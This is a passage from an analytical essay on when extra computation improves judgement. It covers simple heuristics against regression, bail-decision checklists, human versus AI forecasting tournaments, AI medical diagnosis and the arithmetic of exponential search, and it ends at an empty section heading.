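Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, later ran a similar contest on 63 data sets. They used logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, and added a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of tests, and a rule that always relies on the same single cue. This is how often each method was right about new comparisons:

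| Method | 20 data sets (1999) | 63 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 74.3% |
| Tallying | 69% | 72.5% |
| Regression | 68% | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | – | 74.6% |
| One cue only | – | 73.4% |

Regression scored highest in the larger comparison, but it beat take-the-best by less than half a point and the worst method by only 2.2 points.

The methods' ranking depends on how many examples they learn from. When Şimşek and Buckmann added examples one at a time, tallying was generally the most accurate at first, but the other methods later overtook it. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed one of the original data sets, about house prices, and found that take-the-best beat regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019), logistic regression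 did best on a large data set about car mileage, except with the smallest training sample.

A simple rule takes few examples to learn because there is little to learn. To use tallying, for instance, a person needs to learn only which way each cue points. Suppose a cue is right in 80% of comparisons. After seeing one example, a person has an 80% chance of guessing the cue's direction correctly, and will get 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of new comparisons right on average. This rises to 74% after three examples and 77% after five, but it cannot exceed 80% however many examples the person sees.

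Şimşek and Buckmann also tested whether more computation would improve take-the-best itself. With ten cues, each of which could point either way, the rule has 3.7 billion possible versions. In an earlier study of German cities, the best version fitted 75.8% of the known comparisons, while ordering the cues by validity fitted 74.2%. Şimşek and Buckmann tried an ordering that chose each cue for how well it handled the comparisons that earlier cues had left undecided. In 35 of the 63 data sets, this ordering predicted new comparisons worse than ordering by validity at some sample sizes and never better. The reverse was true in only four data sets.

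Methods that compute much more do perform somewhat better. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) compared heuristics with other methods, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Across 56 data sets, the heuristics were on average a few percentage points behind the best method. But extra computation can add little when the simple method is itself a regression. In *PMLBmini*, Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024) tested deep neural networks and automated model-building programs on 44 data sets with at most 500 cases each. These methods often failed to do appreciably better than logistic regression.

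### Why a flexible method can predict worse

Statisticians explain these results by splitting a method's average error on new cases into three parts:

**expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise**

Bias is the distance between the truth and the method's average answer across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the answer changes from one sample to another. Noise is the error that no method can remove, and it is the same for every method.

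Suppose a driver wants to predict how much longer a trip will take in the rain. In this invented example, rain adds 10 minutes on average across all roads, and the average delay differs from road to road with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. On any one road, the delay also varies from one rainy day to the next with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

Always adding 10 minutes has no variance and an average squared bias of 5² = 25. Averaging the delays from n rainy drives on that road has no bias but a variance of 100/n. After one drive, the average is far worse than the fixed rule, with an error of 100 compared with 25. The two are equal after four drives, and after 20 the average is far better, with an error of 5 compared with 25.

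Both drivers also face noise of 100, so after 20 drives their total errors are 105 and 125. The flexible method has removed four-fifths of the avoidable error, but this reduces the total by only 16%. When noise is this large, a method that learns much better improves predictions only slightly.

Regression has the same difficulty with every weight it estimates. In the 1999 contest, it fitted the known cases better than tallying did but predicted the new ones worse, because some of the patterns it had fitted were accidents of the sample, a problem called overfitting. Early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, which Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, indicated that tallying does well when the cues overlap and together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, and there are ten or fewer examples per cue. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) use the term "bias bias" for researchers'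 attempts to eliminate bias while neglecting variance.

### If computation were free

Gigerenzer and Brighton go further in interpreting these contests. They argue that even if information and computation took no time or effort, using more of either would typically make predictions worse beyond some point, and that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies". If so, the budget shortfall on such problems would be close to zero.

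An agent with unlimited computation can also run take-the-best, so its best possible score is at least as high as the heuristic's. The contests in which take-the-best beats regression don't show that more computation is useless, because some other method might beat take-the-best with the same information.

In the rain example, another method does beat the fixed rule. The driver can treat the usual 10 minutes as if it were four extra drives:

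**estimate = (4 × 10 + the sum of the n delays observed) / (n + 4)**

Four is the right number here because the variance between days (100) is four times the variance between roads (25). The average squared error, leaving out the noise, is then 100/(n + 4):

| Rainy drives observed | Always add 10 minutes | Average of the drives | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
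| 20 | 25 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 1 | 0.96 |

The mixture is best in every row. It uses all the examples, but gives them little weight while there are only a few.

Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best lie at the far end of a similar scale. In Bayesian terms, the 10 minutes is a prior belief, and the four imaginary drives are its strength. Their model for tallying extends ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

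**squared error on the examples + θ · (sum of the squared weights)**

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ rises, the prior belief that the weights are small gets stronger, and all the weights shrink. Parpart and colleagues proved that if the agent knows which way each cue points, the weights also become equal relative to one another. Only their relative sizes matter when choosing between two options, so with an infinitely strong prior the method is tallying. They obtained take-the-best from a different prior, which treats the cues as if they did not overlap.

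They then tried the whole range of strengths on the 20 data sets Czerlinski and colleagues had used. For both models, an intermediate strength predicted best on every data set. In the model where the agent knew the cues' directions, even ordinary regression beat tallying. Some of tallying's earlier success therefore came from regression getting the directions wrong. *Robust priors for regularized regression* builds on this idea by deriving a regression's prior from tallying.

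These results show that a better strength exists for each data set, but an agent still has to know it or work it out. The argument that more information never hurts also depends on a correct prior, one that matches how cues and outcomes are related in the world. Suppose the delays on different roads varied by 50 minutes instead of 5. After four drives, the mixture would have an average squared error of 631, against 25 for the plain average. Always adding 10 minutes would be even worse, at 2,500. A heuristic can't overfit because evidence doesn't change it, but this also means that evidence can't correct its built-in belief if that belief is wrong.

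Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, argues that further inference can hurt even an agent with unlimited computation, if it doesn't know how reliable its own beliefs and evidence are. Bogdan's agent has a prior about the answer and a further prior about its own precision, a number that sets how far it should trust both its starting beliefs and its cues. As it looks at cues, it learns about the answer and about its own reliability. The agent counts the first as a benefit and the second as a cost, and stops when

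**expected information about the answer from the next cue < expected further shift in its belief about its own reliability**

This score comes from active inference, a theory that explains behaviour as minimising expected free energy. Bogdan proves that the agent stops after a finite number of cues if its prior about precision gives enough weight to extreme values, and that under a further condition it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

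In a simpler model with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was best in only 40 of the 1,875 cases Bogdan tried. In most of those 40, the first cue was right about 99% of the time and the others were little better than chance. Bogdan considers the other model, which uses continuous quantities, more robust.

Parpart and colleagues judge an agent by how often it is right. Bogdan's agent is also penalized for becoming more committed to a view of its own reliability, and Bogdan accepts that uncertainty about reliability would not produce the result without this penalty. In the yes-or-no model, an agent that is unsure enough of its prior should ignore every cue. Suppose that it starts at 50–50 and can look, without effort, at a cue that is right 90% of the time. Looking would raise its accuracy from 50% to 90%. An agent that wants correct answers has no reason to penalize the shift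 in belief unless the shift does some harm of its own.

Bogdan also tested the theory on seven language models. Longer written reasoning lowered their scores by about 17 percentage points on questions with no settled answer, but caused no such loss on matched questions with definite answers. This fits the theory, but the extra steps were text the models wrote themselves, not new cues from outside, so the models may have reasoned badly for longer.

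### Judges and checklists

In the contests, the simple rules came from researchers. Bail decisions let us compare judges, a simple rule and a method that computes more on the same cases. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) chose bail as a test because the decision depends on predicting what a defendant will do if released. In New York City, their model predicted missed court dates better than judges did, and they estimated that following it would have put fewer people in jail.

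Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, asked how much of that improvement needs a complex model. They had records of 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large city. From a third of them, they built a random forest of 1,000 trees that used 64 facts about the defendant and the charges. They also fitted a regression to just two facts, age and previous missed court dates, and rounded its weights to whole numbers:

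| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who has missed two court dates scores 10 and is released, while a 23-year-old who has missed one scores 12 and must post bail.

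This rule is hard to evaluate because it would release some people whom judges kept in jail, and nobody knows whether those people would have come to court. Jung and colleagues used the real outcome where the rule and the judge agreed, and a statistical model's estimate based on similar defendants where they disagreed. Suppose the rule and the judge agree on 80 of 100 defendants, and 10 of those 80 missed court. If the rule would release the other 20, and similar people who were free missed court 20% of the time, the model estimates that 4 of the 20 would miss court. The estimated rate of missed court under the rule is then (10 + 4)/100, or 14%.

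This estimate will be too low if the judge noticed something that the records leave out, such as signs that a defendant was about to flee. Jung and colleagues recalculated it with a hypothetical unrecorded trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve their odds of missing court. This typically moved the estimate by half a percentage point. Tripled odds moved it by about one point.

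The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed court. The checklist would release 84%, with an estimated 13.6% missing court, so about half as many people would have to post bail. The random forest did almost exactly as well as the checklist. Nearly every judge with at least 1,000 cases did worse than both.

The checklist was within the judges' limits because it only required adding two numbers, although finding the points took a computer and thousands of cases. Most of the gap between the judges and the random forest is therefore strategy shortfall. The judges were probably not pursuing another legal aim, because the law in that jurisdiction did not allow them to consider danger to the public. Information that only the judges had doesn't seem to explain the gap either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang,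 2023) found that 90% of judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

The judges' decisions were only loosely related to risk. They released about half of the young defendants who had missed four or more court dates, and about the same share of older defendants who had missed one. Some judges released over 90% of defendants and others only 50%.

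Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found that judges in Harris County, Texas, decide whether to grant release on a personal bond much as simple rules would. For 17 of 21 judges, a small decision tree reproduced at least 85% of decisions, after the researchers had set aside cases that no good tree could explain. Judges refused release in 82.5% of cases, however, so a rule that always refused would also match most decisions. But the judges' rules differed. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same judge ruled the same way 76% of the time, while two different judges agreed about 55% of the time.

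People predict better when they can learn from feedback. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which ordinary people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. People matched the algorithms when they had a short list of facts and immediate feedback. On three other data sets, the algorithms predicted better than people, and the gap was larger when people got no immediate feedback.

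Jung and colleagues also built checklists for 22 other data sets, on subjects such as credit and heart disease. Given one case of each kind, such as a malignant and a benign tumour, a five-item checklist ranked the pair correctly 87% of the time on average, about as often as regression using every available fact. A random forest ranked 92% of pairs correctly, making nearly 40% fewer mistakes. The researchers also ran another program for up to six hours per data set to search for the best checklist. Its checklists classified 86% of cases correctly on average, the same as those their own method produced almost instantly.

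They explain why rough scores work with a formula. If simplifying a rule adds random error to its scores, then

**new ranking accuracy = Φ[Φ⁻¹(old ranking accuracy) / √(1 + γ)]**

where Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability, and γ is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of scores among cases of the same kind. If the old accuracy is 90%, a γ of 0.1 lowers it to 89%, a γ of 0.25 to 87%, and a γ of 1 to 82%. A small error rarely changes which of two cases ranks higher, because most pairs are far enough apart.

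Jung and colleagues included only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the listed facts. They left out image recognition, where the cues are thousands of pixels and no single pixel is very informative.

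## Are skilled people already near the limit of what can be judged or predicted?

When outcomes are very noisy, as with the rain delays, even a much better method improves predictions only slightly. Some writers believe that many important problems are like this, and that trained people already get most of what they can from the available information. On those problems, an agent with far more computation would do only slightly better.

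The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines far outplay people at chess because people think slowly, but they say most work doesn't require long, fast calculations. In many other areas, they expect a high level of unavoidable error, and they think "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

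François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI systems' abilities, made a more general claim in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In his view, a mind turns information into good decisions, but it can't get more out of the information than it contains. He compares improving a mind to making a ball rounder, which hardly changes the ball once it is nearly spherical. He accepts that even clever people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will think faster and remember everything, but he argues that people can already get most of these advantages from outside tools.

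Chollet is right that performance has a bound, since no agent can do better than the optimum that full computation would reach. The disagreement is about how far below that optimum skilled people are.

### What a perfect forecaster still loses

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score:

**Brier score = (probability given to the event – outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

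Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70%. If the event happens, the score is 0.3² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no forecaster can do better. In general, when the true chance is p and the forecaster says q,

**expected Brier score = p(1 – p) + (q – p)²**

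A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 70% gets a Brier score of 0.22 on average. Of that, 0.21 is irreducible error, and the avoidable mistake of ten percentage points adds only 0.01. Good and mediocre forecasters can therefore have similar scores.

However, nobody can observe p. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each, and 70 of them happen. The forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply, and scores 0.21, the same as the perfect forecaster above. But perhaps a better analyst could have seen from the same information that half of the events had a 95% chance and the other half 45%. That analyst would also be well calibrated but score 0.15, so almost a third of what looked like irreducible error would have come from not telling the events apart.

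In some fields there are good reasons to expect a limit that more thinking can't remove. Smith gives the example of chaotic systems, in which tiny measurement errors keep growing. Suppose errors in measuring today's weather double every day, and a forecast is useless once they have grown a thousandfold. The forecast is then good for about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add another ten days, but a faster computer would add nothing if the old one already did the calculation perfectly.

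### Professionals against machines

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare professional forecasters with AI programs, or bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, and combined each team's answers into one forecast. When an event happened, the bots' score was

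**100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)**

A negative score means that the professionals did better. This table also shows what each score would mean on a question where the professionals gave 70% to what actually happened:

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | –11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | –8.9 | 64% |
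| First quarter of 2025 | –17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | –20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | –1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | –0.26 | 70% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between the professionals and the bots. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Cup by 20 August. When that Cup ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places, and the news agency AFP reported that no AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that make these bots,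 had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

A tournament of fifty questions involves a lot of luck, so the team comparison is better evidence than the Cup. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust for this statistically. The Metaculus team comparisons avoid this problem because both sides answer the same questions at about the same time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's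 comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company said that AI had not matched its forecasters in its own work for clients, although the sample was small.

### Why a tie does not reveal the limit

The team comparison is so far consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has caught up with trained people but not clearly passed them. The two would tie if both were at the limit, but also if the bots, which gained almost 19 points in a year, were in the process of overtaking people. The change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

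AI systems might also tie with people because they use people's forecasts. Half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar sites, where the price or the crowd's forecast serves as a probability. Both the superforecasters and most of the AI systems could see this figure. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared how the benchmark's own simple AI models did with and without it. Without the figure, their results were equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%, and with it they reached about 0.10. Simply copying the figure would have done better still, scoring about 0.08. A model that relies this heavily on a human crowd will usually end up near the crowd's level, even if much better forecasts are possible.

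Very few forecasters improve on the crowd. Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters came close to being clearly better, scoring 0.083 on 57 questions against the market's 0.100 (lower is better), but a difference of this size could still be luck.

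Combining forecasts can show that a forecaster is below the limit, even if we don't know where the limit is. Suppose the true chance is 70%, one forecaster says 60% and another says 80%. Each scores 0.22 on average (lower is better), but the average of their forecasts scores 0.21. If both had the same information and combining their forecasts helps, neither had made full use of that information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone. Either the traders had not made full use of their information, or the AI system had found information that they hadn't.

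More computation also helped bots. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, each with two versions of the same model, and the version that reasoned for longer scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, for example, it scored 11.3 and the standard version scored 4.6. The standard versions were therefore below the limit, but we can't infer from this whether the professionals were too.

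### The argument from sports and films

Daniel Reeves expects AI forecasters to level off near the human level, and bases this partly on *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he co-wrote with Goel and others. The study compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films. One model for American football used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. The model for films used the number of screens showing a film and how often people searched for it online. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for box-office takings. Thousands of people with money at stake barely improved on models that used two facts, so there may be little more for a better forecaster to find.

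In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that even obvious improvements look small on the study's measure of error. Adding the two teams' records to a forecast based only on which team was at home reduced the error about twice as much as switching from the model to the market did. By that standard, the market's extra 3% is a substantial improvement.

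Alexander also argued that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since people wouldn't watch a game whose result they already knew. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.21, only 0.04 better than always answering 50%. A perfect forecaster would get the same score on events with a 70% chance. The professionals on Metaculus scored about 0.12, which is 0.13 better than always answering 50%, and a perfect forecaster would get that score on events with an 86% chance.

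The professionals did better partly because some of their questions were easier. For example, almost anyone can predict that the United States won't bomb Canada next month. The comparison shows that the limits on predicting sport don't apply to politics, but it doesn't show how close the professionals are to the limit on their own questions.

Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams and repeated their analysis on games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of their data. The typical error was 13.5 points for the model that used the teams' records, and 13.2 and 13.0 for two betting markets, so the markets' advantage was still small when the teams were unequal. This is good evidence about football, where a team's record sums up most of what matters. It is harder to think of two facts that would sum up most of what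 matters to whether a government will fall.

### A rough estimate of the ceiling

Alexander then tried to estimate how good a forecaster could possibly be. He used a scale on which always answering 50% scores –20, GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect score is about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He then asked what would happen if the best possible AI improved on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on its predecessor.

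He considered three such advances:

- **From simple models to markets.** An improvement as large as the one in the 2010 study would take AI to 56.
- **From ordinary professionals to Samotsvety.** By its own generous accounting, Samotsvety raised the best score from 35 to 50, and another step of that size gives 65.
- **From chess champions to chess programs.** The best programs can now beat top players after giving up about 2.4 pawns at the start. Alexander rounded this to three pawns, or about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the difference between Samotsvety and ordinary professionals would take AI to about 85.

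He then translated these scores into probabilities. Suppose a market dominated by good human forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On average, the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which comparison is right.

These numbers look disappointing, but they are averages over many events, and they include those where the AI's forecast moved the wrong way. Suppose the AI divides events that the market prices at 50% into two equal groups, and gives one group a 64% chance and the other 36%. If it is well calibrated, 64% of the events that happen will come from the first group and 36% from the second. Its average forecast for events that happen is then 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or 54%. Here is the same calculation for all three estimates:

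| Past advance | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts that would produce it | Brier score | Expected profit on a 50-cent bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (market price) | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 cents |
| Simple models to markets | 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.23 | 14 cents |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.22 | 17 cents |
| Chess champions to programs | 62% | 26% or 74% | 0.19 | 24 cents |

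Each bet costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Even on the lowest estimate, an AI that could keep betting at that price would earn an average of 28% per bet, although its Brier score would be only 0.02 better than the market's. In practice, its bets would soon move the price. But a government deciding whether to prepare for an event would also benefit from knowing that the chance of the event was 64% rather than 36%.

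The method is very rough. Alexander guessed some of the scores on his scale and relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. Chess programs can also practise against themselves millions of times, though he thinks this affects how easily AI can reach the limit, not where the limit is. A more serious problem is that all three estimates are based on the size of past improvements, not on measurements of how predictable world events are. They are reasonable guesses about what another improvement might look like, but AI could stop well short of them or go well beyond.

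Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will end up far better than the best human forecasters. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves says Alexander is too ready to extrapolate AI's recent progress. But Reeves also thinks Alexander would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if they turned out to be right about irreducible error in forecasting.

The limit probably also varies a lot between questions. Alexander suggests that someone who understood AI and economics perfectly could predict almost exactly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. No amount of understanding would let someone predict a coin toss that well. An average over all questions could therefore hide some that a better forecaster would predict much more accurately.

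### Diagnosis has more room

A doctor making a diagnosis also works from incomplete evidence, but the patient already has the disease. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system it describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

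Blanco (2026) reports in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* that the system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that the harder set contained 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The other set contained more typical emergency cases.

| | Hardest cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 22% | – |
| Physicians with references | 36% | 47% |
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |

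If MAI-DxO can get 83% of the hardest cases right, the lowest possible error rate on them is at most 17%. Physicians with textbooks and web search were therefore at least 47 percentage points below the highest possible accuracy. No one can make a similar calculation for political forecasting, because no forecaster has yet done that much better than the professionals.

However, the physicians were generalists, and hospitals usually send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Journals also tend to choose cases that puzzled doctors, which makes doctors look worse than they are in ordinary practice. The gap on the emergency cases was 33 points. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would be better off.

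Narayanan and Kapoor's specific prediction was about forecasting, so this study of diagnosis doesn't contradict it. But the study suggests that people can be far from the limit in skilled work that depends little on quick reactions. It also tests Chollet's point about outside tools. With references, the physicians got 14 more cases in 100 right, but MAI-DxO got 47 more right than physicians with references did. Doctors who could consult MAI-DxO would presumably do much better, but most of the improvement would come from the machine.

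The study can't fully separate the effects of knowledge and computation, because knowledge must account for some of the other 47 points as well as those 14. A doctor has to suspect a rare disease before looking it up, and has time to read only a few pages. A model that learned about the disease in training can recognise it at once.

MAI-DxO spends extra computation on each case by simulating a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and decide which test is worth its cost. Yesil (2026) says in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that the panel improves accuracy but that the underlying models account for most of the performance. If so, most of the gap comes from what the models had learned before they saw the case.

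Whether this counts as a shortage of computation depends on what information we count the doctor as having. If we count only what the doctor remembers, the model has an advantage in information. If we count everything in the library and on the web, the doctor had access to much of the same material but lacked the time and memory to use it. In that case, what the model learned in training is the result of earlier computation. A doctor who could read the whole medical literature before each appointment would presumably diagnose far better too.

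Researchers could give doctors a month for each case. If the doctors did much better, that would mean lack of time had limited them. Researchers could also test the underlying models without the simulated panel to measure how much the panel adds.

### Patterns that no one can hold or share

Chollet's argument about tools assumes that a group of people with notes and computers can do most of what one larger mind could. Smith doubts this because people in a group can share only the patterns they have noticed and can put into words. A computer can work with a pattern spread over a huge amount of data without first simplifying it enough to explain.

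Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws", meaning regularities that are reliable enough to use but too complicated for any person to grasp or communicate. His main example is language. For decades, researchers looked for simple rules that would let a computer converse like a person, and made little progress. Large language models now converse well, although nobody can write down the rules they follow. Smith suggests that economics, politics and some physical processes, such as turbulence in air, might also have cloud laws.

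Smith gives a more practical example from the German company Zeiss, which makes extremely precise mirrors for chipmaking machines. He says nobody at Zeiss knows exactly how the company makes them, because the knowledge consists of small tricks spread among many employees. He imagines a factory that records everything its workers do and uses AI to find which small changes improve the product. No worker, however clever, could do this alone, because no one can watch the whole factory at once.

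If Smith is right, error that looks irreducible to every human forecaster might be reducible. A forecaster who gives 70% to 100 different events may be missing differences between them that would take thousands of weak clues to detect. Human judgment would then seem close to the limit Chollet describes only because people can't detect those differences.

Smith's idea is still a conjecture, and he doesn't expect such patterns everywhere. He had earlier suggested that AI might never become much better than the most thoughtful people at deciding where to have lunch. The programmer Alex Towell criticizes Chollet more strongly. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but considers the rest of Chollet's statement "mostly wrong".

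Researchers can look for such patterns by giving a powerful learning method many more clues than a person could use and measuring how much it improves on a simple rule. In the bail records, 64 facts predicted missed court dates hardly better than two. For world politics, nobody has yet shown that a machine can find patterns that professional forecasters miss. The first good evidence would be bots clearly outperforming the professionals when both use the same public information.

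## What does extra computation buy when good answers must be searched for?

Unlike a forecaster, a chess player has all the information needed to identify the best move, because the rules and the position determine it. There is no irreducible error, but the player has to find that move among an enormous number of worse ones. An agent with unlimited computation would always find it. How much an agent gains from more, but still limited, computation depends on how quickly the number of possibilities grows.

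### The arithmetic of exponential search

Suppose a driver has 40 parcels of different weights and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly one tonne. Each parcel is either in or out, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible loads, about a trillion. Every extra parcel doubles that number. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more parcels in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The number of possibilities grows even faster in games. If a player has 30 legal moves each turn, looking one move further ahead means examining 30 times as many positions. A thousandfold increase in computation adds only about two moves of look-ahead, because 30² is 900.

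Chess programs do better by skipping lines that can't affect the choice. If one reply already wins the player's queen, the program doesn't need to examine the other 29 replies. When a program looks at the strongest moves first, this pruning cuts the effective number of moves per turn to about its square root, here 5.5. The same thousandfold increase then lets it look about four moves further ahead. Pruning also doubles how far ahead the program can look on its original computer, for example from 8 moves to 16, which would otherwise require a computer about 650 billion times faster.

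A similar trick works for the parcels. The driver's computer splits them into two groups of 20 and lists every possible total for each group, about a million per list. It sorts the lists and looks for two totals, one from each list, that add up to one tonne. This takes millions of steps instead of a trillion, although the computer has to store the lists. The number of steps grows as 2 to the power of n/2, where n is the number of parcels. In October 2026, OpenAI released a method that reduces the exponent slightly, to 0.49n, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's results.

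This is how many parcels each method can handle, leaving out details such as the time that sorting takes:

| Steps available | Check every load | Split into two groups | OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 40 | 80 | 81 |
| 2⁵⁰ (1,000 times more) | 50 | 100 | 102 |
| 2⁶⁰ (1,000 times more again) | 60 | 120 | 122 |

Splitting the parcels raises the number that can be handled more than two separate thousandfold increases in speed would. It also makes later increases in speed more valuable, since each thousandfold increase now adds 20 parcels instead of ten.

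So an agent may gain more by using some of its budget to look for a better method. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that this is how mathematics often advances. People run into a calculation that is too long or tedious to finish, and invent a new way of representing the problem. John Napier, for instance, devised logarithms to turn long multiplications into additions. In Aenugu's account, a new representation is worth looking for when

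**expected cost of finding it + cost of solving the problem with it < expected cost of continuing as before**

A good representation can also make other problems easier later. Aenugu suggests that people's limited memory pushes them to invent such representations, and that machines might discover more useful ones if they had similar limits.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if, for a problem of size n, its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. The parcel problem is in NP, because anyone can add up the weights in a proposed load and see whether they total a tonne.

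A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP. The parcel problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no NP-hard problem has an efficient method.

Computers can still do well on such problems, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and the cases people care about are often easier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gives examples in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities.

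NP-hardness also concerns exact answers. By 2007, a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route. Finding the shortest route might take vastly more computation, but it would shorten the route by less than one kilometre in every 2,000.

NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so we can't infer from it how well a particular agent will do on a particular problem. Difficulty can grow at the same rate for two agents even if one can always handle problems twice as large.

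The number of steps may even grow more slowly than researchers had assumed. One central NP-hard problem is to decide whether any combination of yes and no answers satisfies a list of conditions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps this takes must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn), where n is the number of answers and δ is a fixed number above zero. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

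If someone found a practical method with a δ of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in computation would add about 100 yes-or-no answers instead of ten. But 杨 notes that turning the result into useful algorithms will still take a lot of work. The result also does not settle whether P equals NP.

### How close an efficient method can get

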